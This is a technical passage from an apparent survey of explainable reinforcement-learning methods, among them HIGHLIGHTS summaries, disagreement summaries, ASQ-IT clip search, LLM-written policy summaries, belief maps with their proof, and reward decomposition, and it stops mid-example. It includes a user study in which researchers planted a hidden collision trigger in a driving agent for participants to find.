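Some later studies subtract the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. Suppose three actions are worth 10 each and a fourth is worth −50. The original score is 60, although almost any choice would do, while the revised score is 0. With values of 10, 2, 2 and 2, both scores are 8. The revised score is high only when one action is much better than all the others, while the original is also high when the agent only has to avoid a terrible one.

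In the first user study, people watched clips of three Pac-Man agents with increasing amounts of training. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), HIGHLIGHTS helped them judge the agents' relative skill better than other summaries did. The same paper describes the clips as representative of the agent's best performance, a drawback for someone looking for faults.

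The score is also unreliable where the agent has learned poorly, because it is computed from the agent's own Q-values. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous may value all its moves about equally when a ghost is near, and HIGHLIGHTS would then leave those moments out. HIGHLIGHTS can also miss routine faults. Little is at stake each time the music recommender plays its overused song, so those queries don't rank highly. At a rate of 10%, twenty queries picked at random would include the song twice on average, so it makes sense to show some random clips alongside the highlights.

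### Showing where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents could watch a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. But good agents often act alike in the most critical states, so the summaries may look the same even if the agents differ elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what the other agent would have done. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, compare the agents directly:

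1. Let one agent, the leader, play, and ask the other at every step what it would do.
2. When they disagree, let the second agent take over for a few steps and record where it ends up.
3. Return to the point of disagreement and continue with the leader.
4. Repeat with the roles reversed, then rank the disagreements and show the two continuations of each together.

The program ranks disagreements by comparing the states the agents reach a few steps later. Each agent rates both end states on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program adds the two ratings for each state. If the leader's end state gets 0.9 and 0.8 and the other agent's gets 0.3 and 0.4, the totals are 1.7 and 0.7, and the disagreement's importance is the difference, 1.0. If two cars overtake on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is correctly 0.

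This formula can miss differences in the agents' preferences. Suppose a cautious car ends up far from traffic, in a state that it rates 0.9 and a fast car rates 0.1. The fast car ends up in a state that the cautious car rates 0.1 and the fast car rates 0.9. Both totals are 1.0, so the importance is 0, even though a buyer would want to know about this difference. The method works best when both agents would rate the same final state higher.

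The user studies are consistent with that interpretation. In the first, 74 people chose the better of two agents in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents used in the study had average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people who saw situations where the agents disagreed chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw a separate summary of each agent. Some people in the second group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed the frog jumping between logs.

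In the second study, 45 people judged which of two cars gave higher priority to a goal such as keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Most people found the two methods equally helpful. Disagreement summaries require both agents' Q-values and a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

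### Letting the user ask for clips

With all these summaries, an algorithm decides what the user sees. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, leave the choice to the user, who describes how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. Drop-down menus offer predicates such as "lane 1" or "behind another car". The program translates the request into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. For clips in which a car moves from lane 1 to lane 4 and stays behind another car, the formula is

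(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame", and U means "until". The program reads the recordings forward until it reaches a frame where a matching clip ends, then reads backward to find where the clip starts. A search takes about 0.2 seconds, and the menus for the highway task allow 30,000 different requests. The method needs only recordings and predicates, with no access to Q-values or weights.

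Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could use the system. Thirty-eight participants matched requests to clips and descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. In four of the six, about 90% answered correctly. Almost all the errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from overlooking the condition on the middle of the clip.

The second study was a debugging task with 13 graduate students. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to hit other cars. Eight students looked for the trigger with ASQ-IT and five with HIGHLIGHTS clips. The ASQ-IT group did better, but this is weak evidence with so few people. One student using ASQ-IT suspected that being above another car was enough, whatever the lane, and proposed searching for clips in other lanes to refute the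 idea. In an earlier task, the same student became confident after 12 clips and never tested the last of four options.

A search can only find behaviour that was recorded, so an empty result doesn't rule out that the agent behaves that way. Searching is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular behaviour, while HIGHLIGHTS gives a newcomer somewhere to start.

### Summaries written by a language model

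Viewers have to work out the pattern behind a set of clips themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. It records 50 episodes, converts every observation and action into a caption, and prompts the model to describe the agent's policy. It generates ten summaries and picks one of middling similarity to the rest, to balance general and specific statements.

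The researchers tested the method on seven agents in small grid worlds. Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, with half credit for partial matches. The students then judged the model's remaining points, and its summaries scored 82% for correctness. The missing 18% may include real behaviour that the videos didn't show, since the model was given 50 episodes, so it isn't a measure of how much the model made up. But at least one claim, that an agent "frequently checks for walls", matched nothing any of the students had seen.

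In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS clips, but the two groups were about equally good at picking out the agent that a summary described. Some participants praised the text for explaining why the agent turned where it did. However, the language model was given only captions of what happened, so any reason in the text was a guess.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, give the language model better evidence about the agent's reasons. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent, then prompt the model to explain each action from the path of tests that leads to it in the tree. In a search-and-rescue task, some agents explored every room before clearing rubble, while others cleared rubble as they found it. The hardest test used moments when both kinds of agent would take the same action. For the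 exploring agents, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time from the tree's path. It never did so from samples of the agent's behaviour, because it treated any agent in a rescue task as one that was rescuing. Even with the path, it named the agent's specific goal correctly only 35% of the time.

Giving the model the path also considerably reduced the content it invented. Giving it samples of behaviour sometimes led to more invention than giving it no information about the agent. Twenty-nine people predicted the agent's next action more accurately with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. But they could not tell which explanations contained invented facts, and they liked the sample-based explanations as much as the path-based ones. The agents in these tests followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers had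 correct answers to compare with. A tree may imitate a trained network less well, and the text would then fluently explain the tree's mistakes instead of the network's behaviour.

Someone has to check the text against the agent's behaviour before readers see it, because readers can't be relied on to notice invented claims. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each pattern in a summary. But clips that fit a claim are easy to find even when the claim is only sometimes true. Searching for exceptions, which ASQ-IT allows, is a stronger test. For example, to test the claim that an agent always turns towards the nearest key, the checker would look for clips in which it turns away.

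## Recording intended outcomes during training

Clips and captions show what a trained agent does, but users have to guess why. Yau and colleagues collect evidence about the agent's reasons during training. Each time the training program updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a table of the future states and actions that value is based on. After training, a user can look up the states and actions expected to follow any action, including one the agent didn't take. The table is very large for all but small tasks.

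### Two futures with the same value

The argument for recording during training starts from a small decision chain without discounting. The agent begins in s₀ and makes two choices:

| State | Action a₀ | Action a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | go to s₁, reward 0 | go to s₂, reward 0 |
| s₁ | end, reward 2 | end, reward 1 |
| s₂ | end, reward 1 | end, reward 2 |

The best routes through s₁ and s₂ each earn 2, so both actions in s₀ have a Q-value of 2, and the value of s₀ is also 2. Someone who knows only the value of s₀ can't tell which route the agent expects to follow. Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity.

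The example proves that a value alone does not determine the expected future. This rules out explaining an agent with a model that predicts its future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values. But Yau and colleagues' theorem is much broader. It states that no post-hoc interpretation is possible in any MDP with several optimal policies. A reviewer of their paper objected that the proof is a single counterexample, which shows only that such an interpretation isn't always possible.

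The reviewer was right, and even in this chain a user can learn more than one number from a finished agent. Suppose the user asks what the agent expects after a₀. The layout of the chain shows that a₀ leads to s₁. The Q-table shows that a₀ is worth 2 there and a₁ only 1, so the agent will take a₀ again and earn 2. Running the policy in a simulator would give the same answer. Only the choice in s₀ is unclear, because the agent has no preference there and the choice depends on how its program breaks ties. The proof also doesn't cover a network's internal activations, and other researchers have found signs of plans inside some trained networks.

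A better reason to keep a record is that a simulator can't always show what the agent learned to expect. The environment may have changed since training, as with the drone's missing chest, or the training data may have represented it badly.

### The belief map and its update

A belief map belongs to one action a in one state s. It has an entry for every state x and every action b, which gives the number of times the agent expects to take b in x from now on, with later visits discounted:

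H(s, a)[x, b] = E[ n₀ + γn₁ + γ²n₂ + … ]

Here nₜ is 1 if the agent is in x and takes b at step t, and 0 otherwise. Step 0 is the action a itself.

After each transition from s to s′ with reward r, the training program makes two updates. Let α be the learning rate and a* the action with the highest Q-value in s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

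The symbol 1ₛₐ stands for a map with a 1 at (s, a) and zeros everywhere else. The first line is the ordinary Q-learning update. The second has the same form but adds 1ₛₐ, which records the visit, instead of the reward. Each line then adds its own discounted estimate of the future, using the same next action. That estimate is zero if the episode ends at s′.

In the decision chain, suppose the agent takes a₀ twice in every episode, α is 0.5, and both tables start at zero. The Q-value and the map for a₀ in s₀ develop like this:

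| Episodes | Q(s₀, a₀) | Map entry for (s₀, a₀) | Map entry for (s₁, a₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| many | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, multiplying the last entry by the reward of 2 gives the Q-value. If the agent also trains on the other route, the map for a₁ accumulates visits to (s₀, a₁) and (s₂, a₁) instead. The two maps then have no visits in common, although both Q-values are 2.

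The table also shows that a map's values can be low because the agent has had little training on that action. In a task where the agent can't return to the same state within an episode, a pair's entry in its own map is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ after k updates. With α at 0.1, the entry is 0.41 after five updates and above 0.99 after fifty. A user can check this entry first. If it is low, the agent has rarely tried the action, and both the map and the Q-value deserve little trust. For the drone, low entries of this kind along the upper route would support the suspicion that it seldom reached the chest.

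Yau and colleagues also give versions of the update for Monte Carlo learning and double Q-learning. Monte Carlo learning updates after the episode ends, using the rewards and visits that actually followed. Double Q-learning keeps two Q-tables to avoid overestimating values. The researchers found minimal differences between the Monte Carlo and step-by-step results.

### Why the map adds up to the Q-value

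Let R(x, b) be the reward for taking action b in state x, and let H(s, a)·R be the sum of the entries in the map H(s, a), each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Induction proves that H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a) for every state and action after any number of updates.

Before training, all entries of H and Q are zero, so both sides are zero. Now suppose the claim holds before some update. The update changes only the map and the Q-value of one pair (s, a), and the new map satisfies

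H_new(s, a)·R = (1 − α) H(s, a)·R + α 1ₛₐ·R + αγ H(s′, a*)·R

= (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α R(s, a) + αγ Q(s′, a*)

= Q_new(s, a)

The second line uses the claim twice, once for (s, a) and once for (s′, a*). Every other pair is unchanged, so the claim still holds after the update. The printed proof for Q-learning mistakenly omits the γ in the last term of the second line, but this doesn't affect the result. Yau and colleagues include the factor in the supplement's proof for double Q-learning.

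The first step of the proof requires H·R and Q to be equal before training, and the simplest way to ensure this is to set both to zero. Developers sometimes start Q-values high to encourage exploration, which would break the equality. Yau and colleagues note that a randomly initialised map doesn't match at first but eventually converges. How quickly it converges depends on how often the agent tries each action. For an action that ends the episode, each update removes a fraction α of the remaining mismatch, so most of the mismatch persists for actions the agent rarely tries.

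The proof also requires a table, because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged, whereas changing a network's weights can alter its output for every state. The reward must depend only on the state and action, or R(s, a) in the second line would not equal the reward r that the agent received. If the reward is random, the developer can add the outcome to the state, as Yau and colleagues did for blackjack. R must also contain the rewards used in training, which may differ from the game's own rewards.

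### The drone's two maps

The drone example meets these conditions if each reward belongs to the action that the drone takes in the square holding the coin or chest. The first action, at step 0, earns nothing on either route. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fully trained maps are:

| Step | Map entry on the route taken | Reward going down | Entry × reward | Reward going up | Entry × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
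| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 4 | 3.26 |
| Total | | | 3.52 | | 3.26 |

The totals are the two Q-values that the drone's owner couldn't interpret on their own.

To answer "Why down and not up?", Yau and colleagues subtract one map from the other. The difference is positive on the squares of the lower route and negative on those of the upper route. Multiplying it by the rewards gives 0.27, the gap between the Q-values before rounding. A person could describe the difference map as "Going down leads to a coin at each of the next four steps, and going up leads to a chest at the fourth."

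Subtraction keeps the answer short by removing outcomes that both actions reach at the same time step, but it only partly removes those that one action reaches later. Suppose two routes end with the same stretch of road, but one reaches it two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later visits count for 0.81 of the earlier ones, so 19% of the shared stretch remains in the difference. A user could mistake this remainder for a place that only one route visits.

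### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tested the method in three standard environments and confirmed numerically that the maps added up to the Q-values. In their simplified blackjack, the player can only hit (take a card) or stick, and the supply of cards is unlimited. The agent trained for 500,000 episodes with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. The researchers added a state for each of the four possible endings (a bust after hitting, or a win, draw or loss after sticking), so the reward depends only on the state. Each game reaches exactly one of these four states, so once training has settled, their map entries can be read as the agent's estimated chances of each ending.

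In one example, the player has 10 and the dealer shows 7. The map for "hit" shows that the agent expects to keep hitting until its total is high enough. The map peaks at 20 because face cards count as 10.

One blackjack example compares a well-trained agent with an under-trained one that learned from a small, fixed set of stored transitions. Both have 7 against a dealer's 5. Each agent's belief map appears next to a forward simulation, which runs the policy in the real game. The maps show that the under-trained agent sticks early because it considers going bust after a hit more likely than the well-trained agent does.

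Sampling can easily produce such an error. In the real game, a player who hits on 15 goes bust with 7 of the 13 card ranks, or 54% of the time, if an ace counts as 1. If the stored data contained only three hits on 15 and all three went bust, the agent would learn that hitting there always fails. A simulator deals from the full range of cards, so it would show the agent's caution but not the false belief behind it. The user can find that belief by opening the map for "hit" at the total where the agent sticks. The map for an earlier hit follows only the actions the agent rates best, so it leaves out a later hit that the agent has learned to avoid.

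This comparison also bears on the reviewers' main doubt. One reviewer asked what a belief map offers beyond forward simulation, which is easy. After seeing an example of this kind in the researchers' reply, the reviewer accepted that a mismatch between belief and environment can be engineered, but wanted evidence that it matters in realistic cases. The meta-review of Yau and colleagues' paper repeated the request. The blackjack agent doesn't provide that evidence, because the researchers deliberately chose the poor training data.

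Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, has a continuous state, so its measurements must be divided into ranges before they can be stored in a table. Yau and colleagues compared maps with forward simulations for a tabular agent and for a deep Q-network. They show only states with the cart in the middle, because it rarely drifted to either side. The network's maps were fuzzier, and the same reviewer asked whether one could learn anything from them except that the agent was doing something reasonable.

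In the taxi task, a taxi on a small grid has to fetch a passenger from one marked location and deliver them to another. The map shows the squares the agent expects to cross, in yellow while the taxi is empty and in green with the passenger on board. A series of maps from one trip shows the expected route at successive points. Yau and colleagues describe the strength of the colour as the agent's confidence that it will visit a square. That is right if future visits aren't discounted and the taxi crosses each square at most once. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, a visit that is certain to happen ten steps away has an entry of 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of being there at step 0. The main text gives the taxi's discount factor as 1 and the supplement gives 0.9, so a reader can't be sure whether a pale square is unlikely to be visited or just many steps away.

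In one taxi example, two routes are equally good, so the actions' Q-values are tied and don't show that the actions lead to different places. The maps show the two routes separately. But if the training program breaks ties at random, the map for an earlier state will blend both routes. The user would see two faint routes and might conclude that the agent is unsure where its moves will take it, when it actually values both routes equally. If the routes cross, the map doesn't show whether the taxi turns or goes straight at the crossing, because it adds up visits without recording which ones belong to the same trip.

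Yau and colleagues present the method as a debugging aid for practitioners, but their paper contains no user study, so there is no evidence that people understand an agent better with these maps. Reviewers asked who the maps were for and whether they would help those people. One reviewer suggested building an agent whose intentions are known beforehand and comparing them with its map.

### An older idea with the same mathematics

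The belief map is closely related to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The successor representation describes a state by the discounted number of future visits to every other state. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives a version that starts from a state and an action, and multiplies the expected visits by the rewards to obtain the Q-value. The version in *SR-Reward* (2025) counts visits to state-action pairs, so it has the same definition as the belief map.

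Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles the successor representation. They say the successor representation is meant to support learning in changing environments, while they want a record that agrees with the agent's Q-values. The formula linking visits, rewards and values predates their work. They contributed the paired update, which keeps the two tables in agreement from the first step of training, and the use of the resulting record as an explanation.

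Work on the successor representation suggests more uses for a belief map. Because the map records visits separately from rewards, a user can change the rewards and recompute the value. The drone's expected number of discounted visits to the chest is 0.81, so going up would be worth more than going down if the chest held more than about 4.33 points. In general, this calculation applies to the behaviour the agent has already learned, and the agent might learn to behave differently if the rewards were different.

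This work also weakens the claim that the information has to be collected during training. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formula for all the expected visits at once:

Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹

P is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. For the taxi's 500 states, an ordinary computer can solve this in well under a second, so an auditor who has the finished policy and knows the transition probabilities can calculate the expected visits after training. If the developer has saved the training data, the auditor can estimate P from that instead, which should reveal false beliefs like those of the under-trained blackjack agent. A record made during training is necessary only when the auditor has neither the transition probabilities nor the training data, or when someone needs to know what the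 agent expected partway through learning.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists two limitations of the successor representation: it assumes a finite set of distinct states, and it depends on one given policy. The belief map has the same restriction on states, but its policy changes throughout training as the action with the highest Q-value changes. If the agent hasn't visited a state for a long time, the map for that state may describe what an earlier version of the agent would have done next. The Q-value is out of date in the same way, so it still agrees with the map.

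### Larger tasks and neural networks

The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 state-action pairs, each with its own Q-value. Each pair also needs a map with 3,000 entries, so the full belief table holds 9 million numbers. Every update changes up to 3,000 of them, while the Q-learning update changes one Q-value. Doubling the number of states would double the Q-table but quadruple the belief table. Many entries stay at zero, so storing only the nonzero ones could save a lot of space, but that wouldn't make the method practical for an agent that sees a different image at almost every step.

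For larger tasks, Yau and colleagues train a second network to output the belief map. Their printed loss evaluates the next action's map in the current state, but the update rule requires the next state, so an implementer would need to correct this. The proof that the maps agree with the Q-values doesn't apply to networks, because networks start with random weights, so the two don't agree at the beginning and nothing forces them to agree later. Yau and colleagues expect a properly set up network to converge to a good approximation, and they report that it worked well in their tests.

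A user can measure the disagreement by computing H(s, a)·R and comparing it with the Q-value. A large gap shows that something is wrong, but a wrong map can also produce a small gap, because value ambiguity applies here too. For example, a network might output a completely false map for "down" with 0.88 visits to the chest and none to the coins, which would still add up to 3.52, exactly the drone's Q-value. With a table, the update rule protects against this because each entry comes from transitions the agent learned from. If the map comes from a network, the user should also compare the predicted visits with recorded episodes from the training environment.

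Other researchers doubt that the full map will work in complex tasks. Towers and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown that such explanations scale to complex environments. Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, warn that training the extra network may fail when there are many combinations of states. They instead estimate values for a few groups of states that the user defines, and can do so after the agent is trained.

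Yau and colleagues propose mapping over human concepts, such as "passenger delivered", instead of individual states. The program would record how often the agent expects to meet each concept. For the taxi, three concepts might be enough to account for the reward: a step taken, a forbidden pick-up or drop-off, and a delivery. The table would then shrink from 9 million entries to 9,000.

The smaller map still adds up to the Q-value if the reward is a weighted sum of the concepts. *Reinforcement Learning* states this condition for successor features, which replace visits to states with totals of chosen features. The drone's reward meets it with two concepts:

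| Action | Expected coins | Expected chests | Coins × 1 + chests × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 3.52 | 0 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0.81 | 3.26 |

If the designer forgot the chest, going up would appear to lead to nothing, and the total would be 0 instead of 3.26, which would reveal the omission. Leaving out something that carries no reward doesn't change the total, so the user can't use it to detect side effects missing from the list. The table also no longer shows that the coins arrive one at a time.

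*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) applies a similar idea. Its agent predicts future totals of features that people understand and bases its preferences between actions on those predictions, so explanations that cite them refer to quantities the agent used. However, the developer has to build the agent this way from the start and supply suitable features.

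### Expected outcomes and intended ones

Yau and colleagues call their explanations "intended outcomes", but a belief map contains every state the agent expects to visit, including those that are side effects of pursuing its goal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate the difference between expecting and intending an outcome with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob expects both outcomes but intends only the payment.

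Their test for telling such outcomes apart compares the agent's action with an alternative. The agent intended an outcome if the alternative would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to burn down the garage, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. When several outcomes are needed together, the intended set must be sufficient and contain nothing superfluous, which excludes side effects.

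The test also works for the drone if we add an invented detail, a dog that sleeps in the square with the first coin and wakes when the drone arrives. Waking the dog does not affect the reward. The alternative to going down is to stay put for the whole episode and earn nothing.

| Guaranteed while the drone stays put | Value of staying put | As good as going down (3.52)? |
|---|---|---|
| The dog wakes | 0 | no |
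| The drone gets the first three coins | 2.71 | no |
| The drone gets all four coins | 3.52 | yes |
| The drone gets all four coins and the dog wakes | 3.52 | yes, but the dog is superfluous |

By this test, the drone intends to get the four coins and doesn't intend to wake the dog. In the belief map, the first coin and the dog share an entry of 0.95. The result also depends on the alternative, going up, which is already worth 3.26. If going up guaranteed any single coin in addition to the chest, it would be better than going down.

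The test is needed because an agent can intend an outcome that contributes no reward. The taxi gets no reward for reaching its passenger, but it has to do so to make the delivery. Treating only the entries that contribute reward as intended would exclude the dog, but it would also exclude reaching the passenger. Ward and colleagues give the similar case of a robot that has to get beans before it can fetch coffee. Their test counts getting the beans as intended, because the robot would skip that step if someone guaranteed its result.

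The size of an entry doesn't reliably indicate what the agent intends either. In another of their examples, a surgical robot operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but would certainly die without it. The robot intends the patient to survive, but if the chance of survival were 10%, an undiscounted belief map would show 0.9 for death and 0.1 for survival.

The longer list in a belief map is sometimes the right one to use. Ward and colleagues note that the law also recognizes indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. A safety reviewer will usually want to know about such side effects. The map is a good source for what the agent foresaw, as long as the outcomes in it aren't all reported as the agent's goals.

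Ward and colleagues also have a version of the test that requires only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to agents that other researchers trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

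A belief map recorded while the first agent was training would not have revealed the problem. The coin and the end of the level were always in the same place, so the agent would have expected to reach both, and the map would have shown a confident forecast of getting the coin. Separating the two required changing the environment. Ward and colleagues caution that their test assumes the agent adapts well to such changes and the tester describes the causes at work in the environment as the agent does. Testing every combination of outcomes is also impractical. A belief map could at least shorten the work by listing the outcomes the agent expected, so the tester knows which ones to try.

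## Splitting an action's value by reward source, event and time step

A belief map divides a Q-value among all the states and actions the agent expects to visit. Answering most questions about a decision requires a coarser division, by type of reward, by expected event, or by when the agent expects the rewards. Several methods train a network to output these parts directly. A simpler approach leaves the Q-value undivided and runs the agent from each possible action to see what happens.

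### Simulating the action and its alternative

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, wanted to answer questions such as "Why do you move up and then right, instead of right until you hit a wall and then up?" Their method has four steps:

1. Turn the user's alternative into a policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named: Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).
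2. Run the agent's policy and the alternative from the current state for n steps, using a transition model that predicts the next state from a state and an action.
3. Translate the simulated states and actions into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", using classifiers trained for this purpose.
4. Report the outcomes that occur on one path but not on the other.

The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the current state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²). It falls to 37% of its full value at a distance of σ and to almost nothing at 3σ. The simulated agent therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to its usual behavior, which shows what it would do after being made to deviate.

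The printed formula sets the bonus from the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards. Both of the drone's first moves earn nothing, so the bonus would be zero and the drone would still go down in the simulated alternative. Using the gap in Q-values instead, which is 0.27, fixes this. A bonus 10% larger than the gap raises the value of going up to 3.55, just above the 3.52 for going down. The drone then continues to the chest without another bonus, because from the next square the chest is worth 3.43 and turning back for the coins is worth 3.35.

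If the environment involves chance, the program can follow the most probable transition at every step. This gives a single path that is easy to describe, but it leaves out unlikely events even when their combined probability is high. If each of seven steps carries a 10% risk of falling into a trap, the agent falls in 52% of the time, yet the most probable path includes no fall. Van der Waa and colleagues mention a Markov chain as the alternative to a single path.

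In a study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for one small grid world and preferred those that covered the agent's strategy and gave ample information. The researchers suspect that explanations of single actions seemed trivial because the best move was usually obvious. The study measured what people liked, and it didn't test the method on a large task, where simulating several policies could take a lot of computation.

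A simulation's results depend on where its transition model comes from. A model learned from the training data would still contain the drone's chest after someone had removed it, but a simulator of the present environment would not. Neither shows how the agent arrived at its Q-values. Lin, Lam and Fern call such explanations unsound in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* because they have no connection to the calculation behind the agent's preference.

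### One value for each source of reward

Reward decomposition makes that calculation visible by keeping a separate Q-value for each source of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed it as an explanation method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). The designer writes the reward as a sum of parts, R = R₁ + R₂ + …, and the agent learns a value Q_c for each part c. The agent chooses the action with the highest total:

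Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Each part has its own Q-learning update:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γQ_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here a* has to be the action with the highest total in s′, and every part has to use it. Suppose the drone is one step away from the fork. If each part used its own best action, the coin value would be calculated for going down and the chest value for going up. The total would be 0.95 × (3.52 + 3.26) = 6.44, even though the drone can take only one route.

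Towers and colleagues use the coins and the chest as the drone's two sources. Going down is worth 3.52 in coins and nothing in chests, and going up is worth 3.26 in chests and nothing in coins. With more sources the comparison gets longer, and a user may want only the reasons that settle the choice. Some invented sources show how to find them:

| Source | Value of going down minus value of going up |
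|---|---|
| Coins | +3.52 |
| Calmer air | +0.60 |
| Less engine wear | +0.30 |
| Noise over houses | −0.54 |
| Chest | −3.26 |

The sources against going down add up to 3.80. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of sources in favour whose total exceeds that figure. To find one, the program adds the sources in favour from largest to smallest until their total exceeds 3.80. Coins alone give 3.52, which is not enough. Adding calmer air brings the total to 4.12, so the explanation is "coins and calmer air" and leaves out engine wear.

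The explanation is short because it leaves out the reasons favoring the other action, so a user who wants to know what the drone gave up must also ask for the negative sources. Its length also depends on how the designer divided the reward. In the original example, "coins" alone is sufficient. If the designer had made each coin a separate source, the three most valuable would add up to only 2.71, so the explanation would need all four.

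Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used bars to show some of their 124 participants how much each reward source contributed to an action's value. These participants' understanding improved significantly only when they also saw saliency maps. The bars don't show when any of the rewards should arrive, and they leave out every event that carries no reward.

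### Values computed from predicted events

Lin and colleagues let the designer choose any events or quantities that people understand, whether or not they carry a reward. Their agent has two networks. The prediction network estimates the discounted future total of each chosen quantity, written Q_F(s, a). The combining network C turns these totals into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The prediction network learns only from the quantities the agent observes, and the combining network learns only from the rewards. The combining network's only input is the predicted totals, so every preference between actions has to come from them.

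If C is a weighted sum, each quantity's contribution to a preference is the difference between the two actions' totals multiplied by that quantity's weight. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the quantities are the parts of the reward and the weights are known. For other functions, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. They average the slope of C for each quantity along a straight line from the rejected action's totals to the chosen action's totals, and use that average as the quantity's weight.

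Suppose the combining network has learned to multiply the number of coins by the chance of getting home, because coins count only if the drone returns. These figures are invented:

| | Coins | Chance of getting home | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Rejected action | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Difference | +1 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Average slope | 0.95 | 3.5 | |
| Contribution | +0.95 | −0.35 | +0.6 |

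The slope for coins is the chance of getting home, which averages 0.95 along the line, and the slope for getting home is the number of coins, which averages 3.5. The two contributions add up to exactly the difference in Q-values. Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property sound. When there are many quantities, the program can select a minimal sufficient set of contributions as before.

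They tested the design on a lunar-landing task, on CartPole and on Tug of War, a two-player strategy game in StarCraft II. On the first two, the agents learned as well as ordinary deep Q-networks. In Tug of War, an agent that predicted 17 quantities, mainly the damage that each type of unit would do to each base, won nearly 100% of its games. A network of the same shape that wasn't trained to predict these quantities never learned to play, probably because passing information through only 17 numbers was too restrictive without that training. By the end of training, the predictions were close to the true future totals, which the researchers found by simulation. They also proved that a table-based version converges if the chosen quantities are informative enough and the training program updates its target tables rarely enough, but the proof doesn't extend to networks.

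An accurate explanation can show that an agent acted for a bad reason. In one CartPole state, the cart was close to the right edge and the agent pushed it left, mainly because of the edge. When the researchers mirrored the state, so that the cart was close to the left edge, the agent still pushed left, towards the edge, and the explanation gave the pole's angle as the reason. The agent had evidently not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

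In a lost game of Tug of War, the opponent was attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent bought almost nothing to defend it. The explanation showed that the agent had predicted the benefit of defending but expected a larger gain from later attacks in the top lane. Further analysis suggested that the agent had never lost to such an attack in training. Explanations like this can help a developer locate a fault, because failing to predict a consequence and giving it too little weight are faults in different networks.

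Lin and colleagues argue that choosing quantities in advance is a reasonable effort where explanations matter, since many tasks already have suitable quantities in their state or reward. But each prediction is a total over the whole future, so it doesn't show the order of events.

### One reward for each time step

Temporal reward decomposition, the method Towers and colleagues apply when they retrain a finished agent, divides the Q-value by time. The network outputs N + 1 numbers for each action. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at the next N steps, and the last is everything after that. With N = 4, the drone's outputs are:

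- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
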